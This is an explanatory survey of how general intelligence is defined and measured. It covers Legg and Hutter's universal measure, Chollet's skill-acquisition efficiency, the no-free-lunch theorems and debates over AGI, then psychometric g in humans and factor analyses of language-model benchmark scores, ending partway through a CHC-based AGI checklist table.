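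Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. His argument for a loop of self-improvement depends on only one of those activities, designing better machines. A system that was excellent at AI research but very bad at law or conversation could start the loop. The argument is therefore a rather weak reason to make breadth the goal, though it is a reason to watch self-improvement closely.

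An intelligence explosion doesn't follow from Good's premises either. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The machines improve forever, but the total gain never reaches two units. If each redesign instead adds 10% to the current level, fifty rounds multiply ability about 117 times. Good's premises fit both cases. Which one occurs depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find and how long it takes to build and test. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats this as a question about growth rates, specifically how much a system gains by using its abilities to improve itself, and calls it an open problem. No definition of intelligence can settle it, though measurements of how much AI systems contribute to AI research provide some evidence.

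### Legg and Hutter's measure

Good could leave "intellectual activities" vague. Anyone who wants to prove things about general machines has to say what counts as one. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter started from an informal definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wrote that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

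$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent, $\pi$, is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will come up heads, winning a dollar when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

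$V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in an environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps any single environment from outweighing the rest. $E$ is the infinite set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.

$K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is very long but has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with each additional bit of complexity. The sum adds up the weighted rewards.

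Legg and Hutter couldn't weight infinitely many environments equally, so they had to favor some. They favored the simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests also depend on this principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be wrong on a test.

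To see how the weighting works, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits. One agent is a generalist that earns 0.6 in each. The others are specialists, each earning the maximum in one environment and nothing in the other two.

| | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | |
| Generalist, earning 0.6 in each | 0.15 | 0.0375 | 0.0094 | 0.197 |
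| Specialist in the simplest | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Specialist in the second | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The generalist easily beats the specialist in the second environment but loses to it in the simplest. It would have to earn more than 0.76 in every environment to score higher overall. Legg and Hutter's weighting therefore does not always reward breadth, although they set out to measure performance across a wide range of environments. Using only three environments exaggerates the problem, because in the full sum a specialist also forgoes reward in every other simple environment. The specialists Legg and Hutter had in mind also score badly. Deep Blue earns a great deal at chess, but chess is complex and so carries little weight. They show that a very basic learner, which only keeps a table of which actions brought rewards, ranks above Deep Blue.

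The formula has no term for learning, but an agent that can't learn will usually score poorly, because it isn't told which environment it is in or what earns rewards there. An environment with a high weight isn't necessarily easy, and a very complex one might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that describes an environment. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter reasonably argue that a definition need not be easy to apply. Mathematicians, for example, define randomness as the absence of any regularity, which no finite set of tests can confirm.

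A more serious difficulty is that a program's length depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter reply that switching computers adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. But four extra bits cut an environment's weight to a sixteenth. If a different computer reversed the three complexities in the table, the winning specialist's score would fall from 0.25 to 0.0156, while the generalist's would stay at 0.197. Michael Timothy Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, cites a proof that the right choice of computer can make any agent optimal by this measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, without which the weights have no obvious justification.

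### Chollet's measure

Legg and Hutter count what an agent achieves. Chollet counts what the achievement cost in information. His measure of skill-acquisition efficiency takes account of three things: what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the test differed from the practice. Simplified, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization required}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

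and the system's intelligence is the average over the tasks, weighted by how much each one matters. Chollet measures all the quantities except skill by the lengths of programs, so he inherits the problem that nobody can compute them exactly.

Suppose two systems learn to process refunds and reach the same test score, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000. A test of skill alone would not distinguish them. By Chollet's measure the first is more intelligent, other things being equal, but not necessarily a thousand times more, because he measures experience by the relevant information that is new to the learner rather than by the number of examples. Repeated examples among the 10,000 therefore count only if the second system was still learning from them. In Chollet's illustration, a fast learner absorbs enough in ten steps, while a slow one needs ninety more of the same lessons. He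 counts all hundred steps as experience for the slow learner but only ten for the fast one, even if it also went through the other ninety.

Made-up numbers show how much the score depends on the other terms. Suppose both systems reach a skill of 0.9 on a task that requires generalization of 0.5, with built-in knowledge of 0.1. If the first needed experience of 0.4, it scores 0.9. If the second needed 4.4, it scores 0.1. Now suppose the developers of the first system had secretly built in most of the rules for refunds, raising its built-in knowledge to 0.6. The system has less to work out, so the generalization required of it falls, say to 0.2. Even with experience of only 0.2, its score drops to about 0.23. Built-in knowledge lowers the score in two ways, by adding to the denominator and by reducing the generalization the task requires. Chollet intended this, because he wanted to separate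 the intelligence of a system from the intelligence of the people who made it.

Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about simplicity. The simplest rule that would have worked in the past may prepare a learner badly for the future, because it leaves out everything that hasn't mattered yet. His example is that a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest behavior that would have maximized candy up to that age would not be well educated. Bennett makes a related claim, that a learner should prefer the least restrictive hypothesis that works, not the shortest. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, this improved generalization by 110% to 500% over preferring the shortest. Binary arithmetic is very different from the situations in which people need to generalize, but the result does show that there are alternatives to Occam's razor.

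Chollet meant his formula to guide research, not to be the "one true" definition, and he built the ARC tests of unfamiliar puzzles on it. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. This view seems sensible. An old doctor who has stopped learning but is still very good at diagnosis is a difficulty for the claim that intelligence is just efficient learning.

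### Wang's limited resources and Bennett's scientist

Chollet's formula has no term for computing power. A system that learned from ten examples by running a warehouse of computers for a year would score as well as one that took a second on a laptop. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, includes such limits in his definition of intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system never has all the facts or time that a perfect answer would require, and it relies on what it has learned from experience. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, which uses the same definition, this is why people give different answers to the same problem at different times.

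Under this restriction, a calculator isn't intelligent, however fast it is, because it never adapts. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, considers every possible environment and every possible future before it acts. It needs infinite computing power, so it never has to cope with too little. The restriction therefore excludes it too, even though Legg and Hutter prove that it gets the highest possible score on their measure of intelligence.

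*What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) tries to build a consensus around a similar definition, adaptation to open environments with limited resources, and calls learning indispensable. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role. The suggestion has merit because a system might revise its beliefs after every failure and still keep failing, and few people would call it intelligent. The reply also notes that we judge animals and human experts partly by whether they succeed.

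Bennett builds on Wang's definition but sets a higher standard, defining AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. His "artificial scientist" can set priorities, and plan and carry out useful experiments. It must therefore learn cause and effect, and balance exploring to gain knowledge against acting on what it already knows. This is a strong form of self-teaching, because the system decides what to find out next instead of learning only from what it happens to encounter, as an assistant that learns from error messages does. The standard is strict for a system meant to match people, since most people have never designed an experiment.

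Bennett adds that nobody can judge software in isolation, because a program's success also depends on the hardware that runs it and the world it acts in. He wants to measure all three together, much as developers now judge a model along with its harness. In his scheme, one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and at least one more. This avoids weighting tasks arbitrarily, but it can't rank most pairs of systems, such as a person and a chess computer, because each can usually do something the other can't.

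### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, imply that any two methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The theorems seem to rule out a system that is good at learning in general, which all these definitions assume is possible.

In a small example, a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to predict the third. There are eight possible strings. For each opening pair, one string ends in 0 and the other in 1, so every rule is right for exactly four of the eight strings, whether it predicts that a pattern will continue or that it will break.

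The theorems are correct, but they depend on giving every possible problem equal weight. Legg and Hutter reply that their measure doesn't do so, since it favors simple environments. Chollet replies that a universe with particular laws of physics is itself a special environment, and the problems that arise in it are nothing like a uniform sample. The theorems do rule out learning without assumptions. Chollet concludes that the knowledge people are born with, about objects, other agents, small numbers and space, is the source of their ability to learn, not a limit on it. A learner can therefore be general across the problems of a structured world if it starts with assumptions that suit that structure.

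Goldfeder and colleagues cite the theorems against any definition that covers literally every computable task, and they add that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will beat it. This is a sound objection to universal ability, but a much weaker one to matching the breadth of a person, which is finite. It also leaves out what tasks have in common. Someone who learns to read, for example, can use the skill for law, cookery and train timetables without learning it again for each. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, and can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Theorems cannot establish how much real tasks share, so it has to be measured.

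### LeCun's case that people are specialists

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, rejects the idea that human intelligence is general. Their paper's main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever. Compared with computers, he is poor at chess, and a program that beats him is no longer hard to write. He seems good only because other people are worse. On this view, evolution made people good at a narrow range of tasks that mattered for survival, and they don't notice how narrow the range is because they can't perceive what they are missing.

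Route-finding and packing problems are better evidence than chess that people are specialists. Chollet, who agrees that they are, reports that people are good at finding a short route through a modest number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. People can pack flat shapes well, solid ones less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score higher on their measure of intelligence than some ordinary learning programs.

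Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk publicly objected to the argument in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis and Musk said that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these, and that with real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

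Both sides are partly right, because they compare human abilities with different things. Humans can solve only a tiny fraction of all computable problems, but they can do far more than a chess program. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim, climb and dance, which is far more than life on the savanna required, but would die at once on Venus. Calling that fitness "general" is reasonable if readers understand that the word covers only conditions on Earth. Goldfeder and colleagues call this limited use of the word a contradiction in terms, which is too harsh. Their stronger argument is that the human range is an odd limit to set for machines, since many useful tasks lie outside it.

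In place of AGI they propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", measured by how fast a system learns new tasks. They present this as giving up generality for specialization, but their definition requires that a system be able to learn to outperform people "at any task humans can do", and at useful tasks beyond those. That is more breadth than most definitions of AGI demand, although it is breadth in what the system can learn rather than in what it can already do. They leave it to others to say what makes a task useful.

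Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on any of this, is to combine strong specialist systems rather than build one generalist for both protein folding and household laundry. For known tasks, that may well be the better design. The argument from unlisted tasks still applies to other tasks, because nobody can have a specialist ready for a job that nobody foresaw. LeCun's objection doesn't weaken the case for learning and is mostly a warning against vague claims about breadth.

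### Whether predicting language already produced generality

Other critics think the goal has already been reached. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the chatbots of the day were general in five ways: they covered any topic people had written about online, performed many kinds of task, worked with images and sound as well as text, handled dozens of languages, and could be instructed by users. Given a description of a new task, or a few examples, the model would attempt it. In their view, this in-context learning separates general systems from narrow ones. A system trained on a hundred tasks is still narrow if engineers chose them all, but in-context learning extends the range to "anything that can be described".

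Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument rests mainly on in-context learning, although it looks like an argument for breadth, and it accepts the argument from unlisted tasks. The disagreement is over whether in-context learning is enough. It covers tasks that someone can put into words, which leaves out a craftsman's manual skill. The model also loses what it learns when the context ends, unless someone saves it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limit their claim to "information tasks" that people can do, that someone can pose and answer in ordinary language, and whose results someone can score. Those are substantial limits for a claim about general intelligence, although office work includes many such tasks.

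Agüera y Arcas defended next-word prediction to Musser by calling language "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it brings a much wider capacity. This is false in people, because some patients who lose the ability to use words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

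Theory gives some support to the view that predicting text well requires broad ability. Legg and Hutter noted in 2007 that predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent, and that a program that compressed human dialogue extremely well could pass the Turing test. Predicting the last line of a detective story, for example, sometimes requires working out who did it. But the result concerns nearly perfect prediction. A real model with a low average error may still fail badly where text is scarce or the right answer rarely appears in print. Legg and Hutter also mention the objection that a small child knows a lot about getting around in the world but would be no use at compressing an encyclopedia.

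Agüera y Arcas has since taken a broader position. MIT's Poggio Lab, introducing a 2026 interview with him, summarizes his book as arguing that intelligence is prediction, from the first self-replicating molecules to modern AI. By that definition, language models are certainly intelligent, but a program that predicts only tomorrow's rainfall is also intelligent to some degree, so the definition no longer helps to tell general systems from narrow ones. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues also argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current systems are generally intelligent. They said the conclusion is straightforward "by reasonable standards", according to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, but much depends on which standards are reasonable.

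Joscha Bach judges intelligence by efficiency. He objects to how much text current models need for training, and he told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need vast computing power for even the simplest query. These objections involve different costs. Developers pay for training once and can then copy the result freely, so the cost per user may be small, but they pay for computing at every query. Neither cost affects what a model can do today, so someone who cares only about results could ignore both.

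Bennett argues that a system that needs many examples will be weak on most problems, because far more problems come with little data than with a lot. If he is right, inefficient learning limits breadth as well as adding expense. In 2025 he also wrote that systems built mainly by scaling up, such as GPT-4, would always struggle with novelty. An OpenAI model's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem a year later is hard to reconcile with this claim, since nobody could have trained the model on examples of the answer. Bennett might reply that newer models combine scale with search, and he already counted OpenAI's o3 as such a hybrid. A system could also produce something new and still have needed an enormous amount of training text.

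### What a definition can settle

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. No one could build it, but it shows how the theories differ. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table would be intelligent if it did well in a wide range of environments, however inefficient it was. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would probably agree, since they hold that anything that passes a good enough test is intelligent, and that if passing isn't enough, people should fix the test. The table scores close to zero on Chollet's measure because its makers put in all the answers and left it nothing to generalize. It isn't intelligent by Wang's definition because it never adapts.

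Each of these conclusions follows validly from a definition. AIXI scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure. No learner outperforms any other on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. A fixed program can't earn a high score under Chollet's formula by having the answers built in. These results are mathematically secure, but they don't establish whether to adopt the definitions they start from.

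Wang says the existing definitions are incompatible but each has value, and proposes four criteria for choosing among them. A good definition should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be simple. These criteria conflict. Common usage has no sharp boundary, and Legg and Hutter's formula is short but leads to a conclusion about AIXI that Wang would reject. People can find out whether a definition leads to fruitful research only by using it.

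The choice also depends on how often new tasks in the world are more than mixtures of old ones. Learning deserves the central place only if this happens often, and these theories can't establish how often it does.

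## What human test scores say about kinds of intelligence

For more than a century, psychologists have measured how much different tasks have in common for humans by giving many people many tests and checking whether those who do well on one also do well on the others. If skill at arithmetic always went with skill at everything else, one good test would be enough to judge a mind, but if abilities were unrelated, anyone who wanted a machine with human breadth would need a complete list of them and would have to check each one separately.

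Dividing intelligence into kinds is also useful in practice. A child who reasons well but reads badly needs different help from a child who does both badly, and a single score hides the difference. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, point out that AI developers have the same problem, since they can't tell from a poor result on a set of tasks why the model did badly or how it will do on a new task.

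### Spearman's table

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared pupils' standing in several school subjects with their musical talent and their ability to tell apart two notes of nearly the same pitch. He expressed each comparison as a correlation, where 1 means that two sets of results rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Classics | French | English | Math | Pitch | Music |
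|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Math | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| **Loading** | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern that psychologists call the positive manifold. The bottom row, from a modern calculation, gives each subject's loading, which is its estimated correlation with a single unseen general factor. The calculation finds the loadings whose products, taken two at a time, come as close as possible to the correlations between subjects. For French and math, 0.88 times 0.75 is 0.66, and the real correlation is 0.67. The fit is worse for math and pitch, where the product is 0.50 and the real correlation is 0.45. The six loadings reproduce all fifteen correlations to within about 0.06.

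Squaring a subject's loading gives the share of the variance in pupils' scores that the factor explains. This share is 92% for classics and 42% for music, and averages 63% over the six subjects. The general factor, or *g*, is usually weaker than this. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, and the share of variance that *g* explains at 40% to 50%. Researchers have found similar factors in dogs, deer and orangutans.

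Spearman concluded that different intellectual activities correlate only because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He declined to discuss what this function was. His raw results were weaker than this claim suggests. At a village school, the average correlation between ratings of the children's intelligence and tests of their senses was only 0.38. He raised this to about 1 by correcting for measurement error. Such corrections are reasonable in principle, because a noisy test makes any real relationship look weaker, but they also magnify mistakes. One of his formulas gave 1.01, which is impossible for a true correlation.

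He also found an exception to his rule. Even after correction, what two Latin exercises had in common overlapped by only 74% with what two French exercises had in common, and the remainder was specific to each language. Narrower groupings like this soon became the main objection to a theory with only one general factor.

### From seven abilities to a hierarchy

In 1938, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed seven separate "primary mental abilities", among them verbal comprehension, number and memory. He disagreed with Spearman partly about how to describe the same facts, because a table of correlations can often be described either as one large factor with some smaller ones or as several factors of similar size. Thurstone at first treated his factors as independent, but he later let them correlate. Researchers can then run the same calculation on the factors themselves and find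 a general factor above them.

The psychologist John Carroll combined the two views in 1993, after reanalyzing a great many earlier studies. *Giftedness*, a review of theories of high ability, describes the three levels of his model. The bottom level contains more than 70 narrow abilities. The middle level contains eight broad ones, including fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge), visual perception, and memory and learning. The top level is the general factor. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had identified similar broad abilities but rejected a single factor above them.

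These models share the name Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, though its three namesakes never agreed on one theory. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts how the test author Richard Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept the joint label in 1999, because two teams developing intelligence tests needed a common name for the model behind their tests. Both men were soon annoyed that people took the label to mean they agreed. McGrew, who worked with both and helped to spread the term, now recommends speaking of CHC *theories*.

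The broad abilities have more support than the top of the hierarchy. McGrew cites an analysis that combined six test batteries taken by more than 3,900 people, in which the CHC classification held for all but one of 66 tests. Critics say that some test designers based their tests on the theory and then used the results to confirm it. McGrew accepts that this happened in the early years but considers the criticism out of date. The criticism still has some merit, because he also says that most major individual intelligence tests are now based on CHC theory. If test makers all write questions to fit the same categories, those categories are likely to appear in the scores.

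### What g might be

McGrew separates two meanings of *g* that people often confuse. Psychometric *g* is a factor calculated from a set of test scores that explains most of what the tests have in common. Theoretical *g* is whatever in the brain produces that factor, and nobody has identified it. Horn thought psychometric *g* was a statistical abstraction that corresponded to no real ability. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently people process information, but admitted it could be a "mathematical artifact".

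Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman's, showed how tests could correlate without any general ability. Suppose a mind consists of 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 skills, half of what each one uses, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. That is close to the usual correlation between human test scores, although no skill in this imaginary mind is more general than any other.

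More recent theories also explain *g* without a single cause. In one, different tasks draw on overlapping mental processes. In another, abilities strengthen each other as a child develops, so that better reading leads to more knowledge, which makes reading easier. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that such theories accept psychometric *g* in a limited form but deny that one thing causes it. Whichever theory is right, *g* predicts school results and job performance. But the cause matters a great deal to anyone who wants to build a mind, because engineers could try to copy *g* if it were a single mechanism, but would have nothing separate to copy if it is a by-product of many overlapping skills.

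### Gardner's eight intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner rejected the general factor more completely. In 1983 he proposed that people have several independent intelligences, now usually listed as eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic (skill in movement), interpersonal (understanding others), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalistic (recognizing and classifying things in nature). According to MDWiki's *Theory of multiple intelligences*, he based the theory on evidence from several disciplines and cultures, not on test-score statistics. Such statistics can still be used to test the theory, because if the intelligences are independent, scores on them shouldn't correlate.

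In *Beyond g*, Visser gave 200 people two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences and a separate test of general ability. Scores across the eight domains were positively correlated and yielded a large general factor. A test of mathematical reasoning and a classification task from the naturalistic domain had the highest loadings on that factor. All the purely cognitive tests correlated significantly with general ability, but the musical and bodily tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not.

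Gardner was therefore wrong about the independence of language, logic and spatial thinking, but he may be partly right about music and movement. With 200 people, a correlation of about 0.14 is normally statistically significant, so any link between general ability and music in Visser's sample was probably weak. The link was much stronger among Spearman's pupils, whose musical ability correlated at 0.51 to 0.63 with their school subjects. However, all of them were taking music lessons, and he used a ranking of their musical ability instead of a test, so diligent pupils may have done well in both music and schoolwork.

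Some factor analyses of tasks based on Gardner's theory have found several distinct factors, which supporters can cite in its favor. But distinct factors can still correlate, as the many kinds of ability in CHC theory do. The evidence against Gardner's theory is against the independence of his intelligences, and it does not settle whether dividing abilities his way is useful.

### Creativity, emotional intelligence and memory

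Carroll's model has no broad factor for creativity. The closest ability is producing many ideas quickly, which CHC theorists group with fluency in retrieving things from memory. How this ability relates to creativity is still unsettled, and McGrew reports a call for research on it.

Emotional intelligence has a stronger claim to being a separate ability. McGrew describes a proposed revision of CHC theory that adds it as a broad ability, beside fluid reasoning and visual processing. This makes sense when it is measured by tests with right and wrong answers, such as saying what a person in a photograph is feeling. Asking people how well they understand others is a poor substitute, since Visser found that people's estimates of their own abilities matched their performance in only some domains. Neither method measures whether someone shares another person's feelings. Visser's interpersonal tests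 were related to general ability, so understanding other people doesn't appear to be entirely separate from other kinds of thinking.

Memory is much more central in the human test data. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, as in multiplying two numbers without paper. Ilić and Gignac cite an earlier paper by Gignac, which estimates that working memory and fluid reasoning share close to 60% of their variance. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, well above the average for two mental tests. The revision that adds emotional intelligence also splits long-term memory into how efficiently people learn new material and how fluently they retrieve it.

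In people, then, learning looks like one broad ability among several, not the source of the others. But the test scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Memory tests typically measure how well someone learns a list of words or pictures in a few minutes, whereas learning a trade takes years. Tests of vocabulary and general knowledge also measure learning, but only its results, so they can't distinguish a quick learner from someone who had more lessons.

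### Language models as test-takers

The same calculations work on AI systems, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy as mathematical, not cognitive. The results show which scores are correlated, but claims about what happens inside the models need other evidence.

In 2023, Burnell, who later led Google DeepMind's catalog of mental abilities, and colleagues analyzed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next piece of a text). Larger models did better on all three, but models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on reasoning and worse on language modeling. A single overall score could hide this trade-off. The sample was small,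 and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual statistical standards, though a second method gave similar factors.

Ilić and Gignac used far more models, 591 after removing near-duplicates from an initial 3,862 in a public collection. On 12 tests, the average correlation was 0.73, and one factor explained 65.6% of the variance, both well above the human figures. They had expected four broad abilities from CHC theory below the general factor, but a statistical model with those four failed. They found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. Three sets of knowledge questions, on subjects as different as law and medicine, correlated at 0.98 or more.

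Later studies have also found a strong general factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports a single general factor across its benchmarks, though some tests with similar content were still correlated after accounting for it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also reports one general factor, based on 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, one component explained 90% of the variance.

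| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 65.6% by one factor |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component, or 77% after adjusting for release date |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and tests. Five human tests that all correlated at 0.5, for example, would give 60% by Krakauer's method, so his 90% is closer to the human result than it looks. The narrow range of tests also raises the figures. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, which is partly why they called their factor "artificial general ability" instead of intelligence.

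### Why models' scores go together

One explanation is that newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so a sample that covers several years will show a strong general factor. The same would happen in a test of children aged 5 to 15, since the older ones would be better at both spelling and sums. Krakauer adjusted for this by comparing each model with the score expected for its release date. The share of variance that one component explained fell from 90% to 77%, which suggests that time accounts for some of the general factor but not most of it.

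Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size, the number of weights. He built a statistical model in which size affects a system's capabilities and those capabilities affect its scores, with some allowance for measurement error. In this model, the dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated capabilities predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than methods based on size and scores alone. Ilić and Gignac found a weaker connection. In their sample, size accounted for only about a quarter of the differences in general ability, and the gains from added size were much smaller above roughly 10 billion weights.

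Even if Kearns is right, models could still have general ability. A larger network may be better at many things because its size gives it some broadly useful capacity, and adjusting for size would then remove the effect along with its cause. His result does show that a general factor among models may give developers little information beyond the number of weights.

Shared training data is harder to rule out. Most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, so a model that has learned more from it will know more law, medicine and history at once. Many models are also modified copies of others. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates partly by comparing the models' names, but this misses related models with different names. Developers also try to score highly on well-known benchmarks, and a company with more money can improve on all of them. To separate these causes, researchers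 would have to train many models that differ in only one respect at a time, which is expensive.

Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening as developers build models that specialize in reasoning. On four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. The second figure comes from just four models, as he acknowledges, so it is weak evidence.

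He also reports that most of the correlations become negative once the general component is removed, and takes this as a sign of hidden specialization. Much of that result follows mathematically from removing the component. His five benchmarks have almost equal loadings, so the remainders of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. The leftover correlations therefore have to average about −0.25 whatever the benchmarks measure, and his average was −0.24. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

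### Differences between individuals and the parts of a mind

All of these studies, of people and of models, measure how individuals differ, so they can't show what a mind is made of. If everyone had the same working memory, no analysis would find a working-memory factor, even though nobody could do mental arithmetic without working memory. Similarly, if more expensive cars were faster, quieter and more comfortable, an analysis would find a general factor among cars, but that would not mean that each car contains a part corresponding to that factor.

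For the same reason, a strong general factor doesn't show how capable a group is. Ilić and Gignac discuss a proposal to define AGI as a pattern of positive correlations across AI systems instead of a human level of ability. Under that definition, a collection of very weak models could have AGI as long as the stronger ones were better at everything. If every model had a perfect score on every test, there would be no general factor despite their high ability, because the scores wouldn't vary and so couldn't correlate.

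Google DeepMind's Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition don't matter for artificial systems, and that these systems have processes people lack. Haznitrama and colleagues give an example from a memory game in which players search boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already ruled out. People did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their earlier moves, and slightly worse when they had to remember them. Several models did very badly on the hard version with pictures even though they had the full record. Forgetting would explain a low score in a person, but not in these models.

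CHC theory can still supply a sensible checklist for a machine meant to do what people do, and Hendrycks and colleagues use it that way in their definition of AGI. But the reason for including each ability has to be that people use it in tasks that matter, since the statistics show only that people differ in it. The checklist also needs items that no factor analysis of current models could suggest. If every model in a sample forgets each conversation when it ends, they all score zero on remembering it a week later. A test on which every model gets the same score correlates with nothing, so factor analysis could not reveal that they all lack lasting learning.

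## Human ability tests applied as a whole to AI systems

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues used CHC theory to create a checklist for AI systems and graded two models against it. The group included McGrew, a psychologist who helped spread the CHC label, and the AI critic Gary Marcus. By their standard, an AGI must at least match a well-educated adult in both breadth and skill.

### Ten domains and two scores

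The checklist has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system with all 100 points is an AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
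| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the chips in a can are moldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the end of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
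| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

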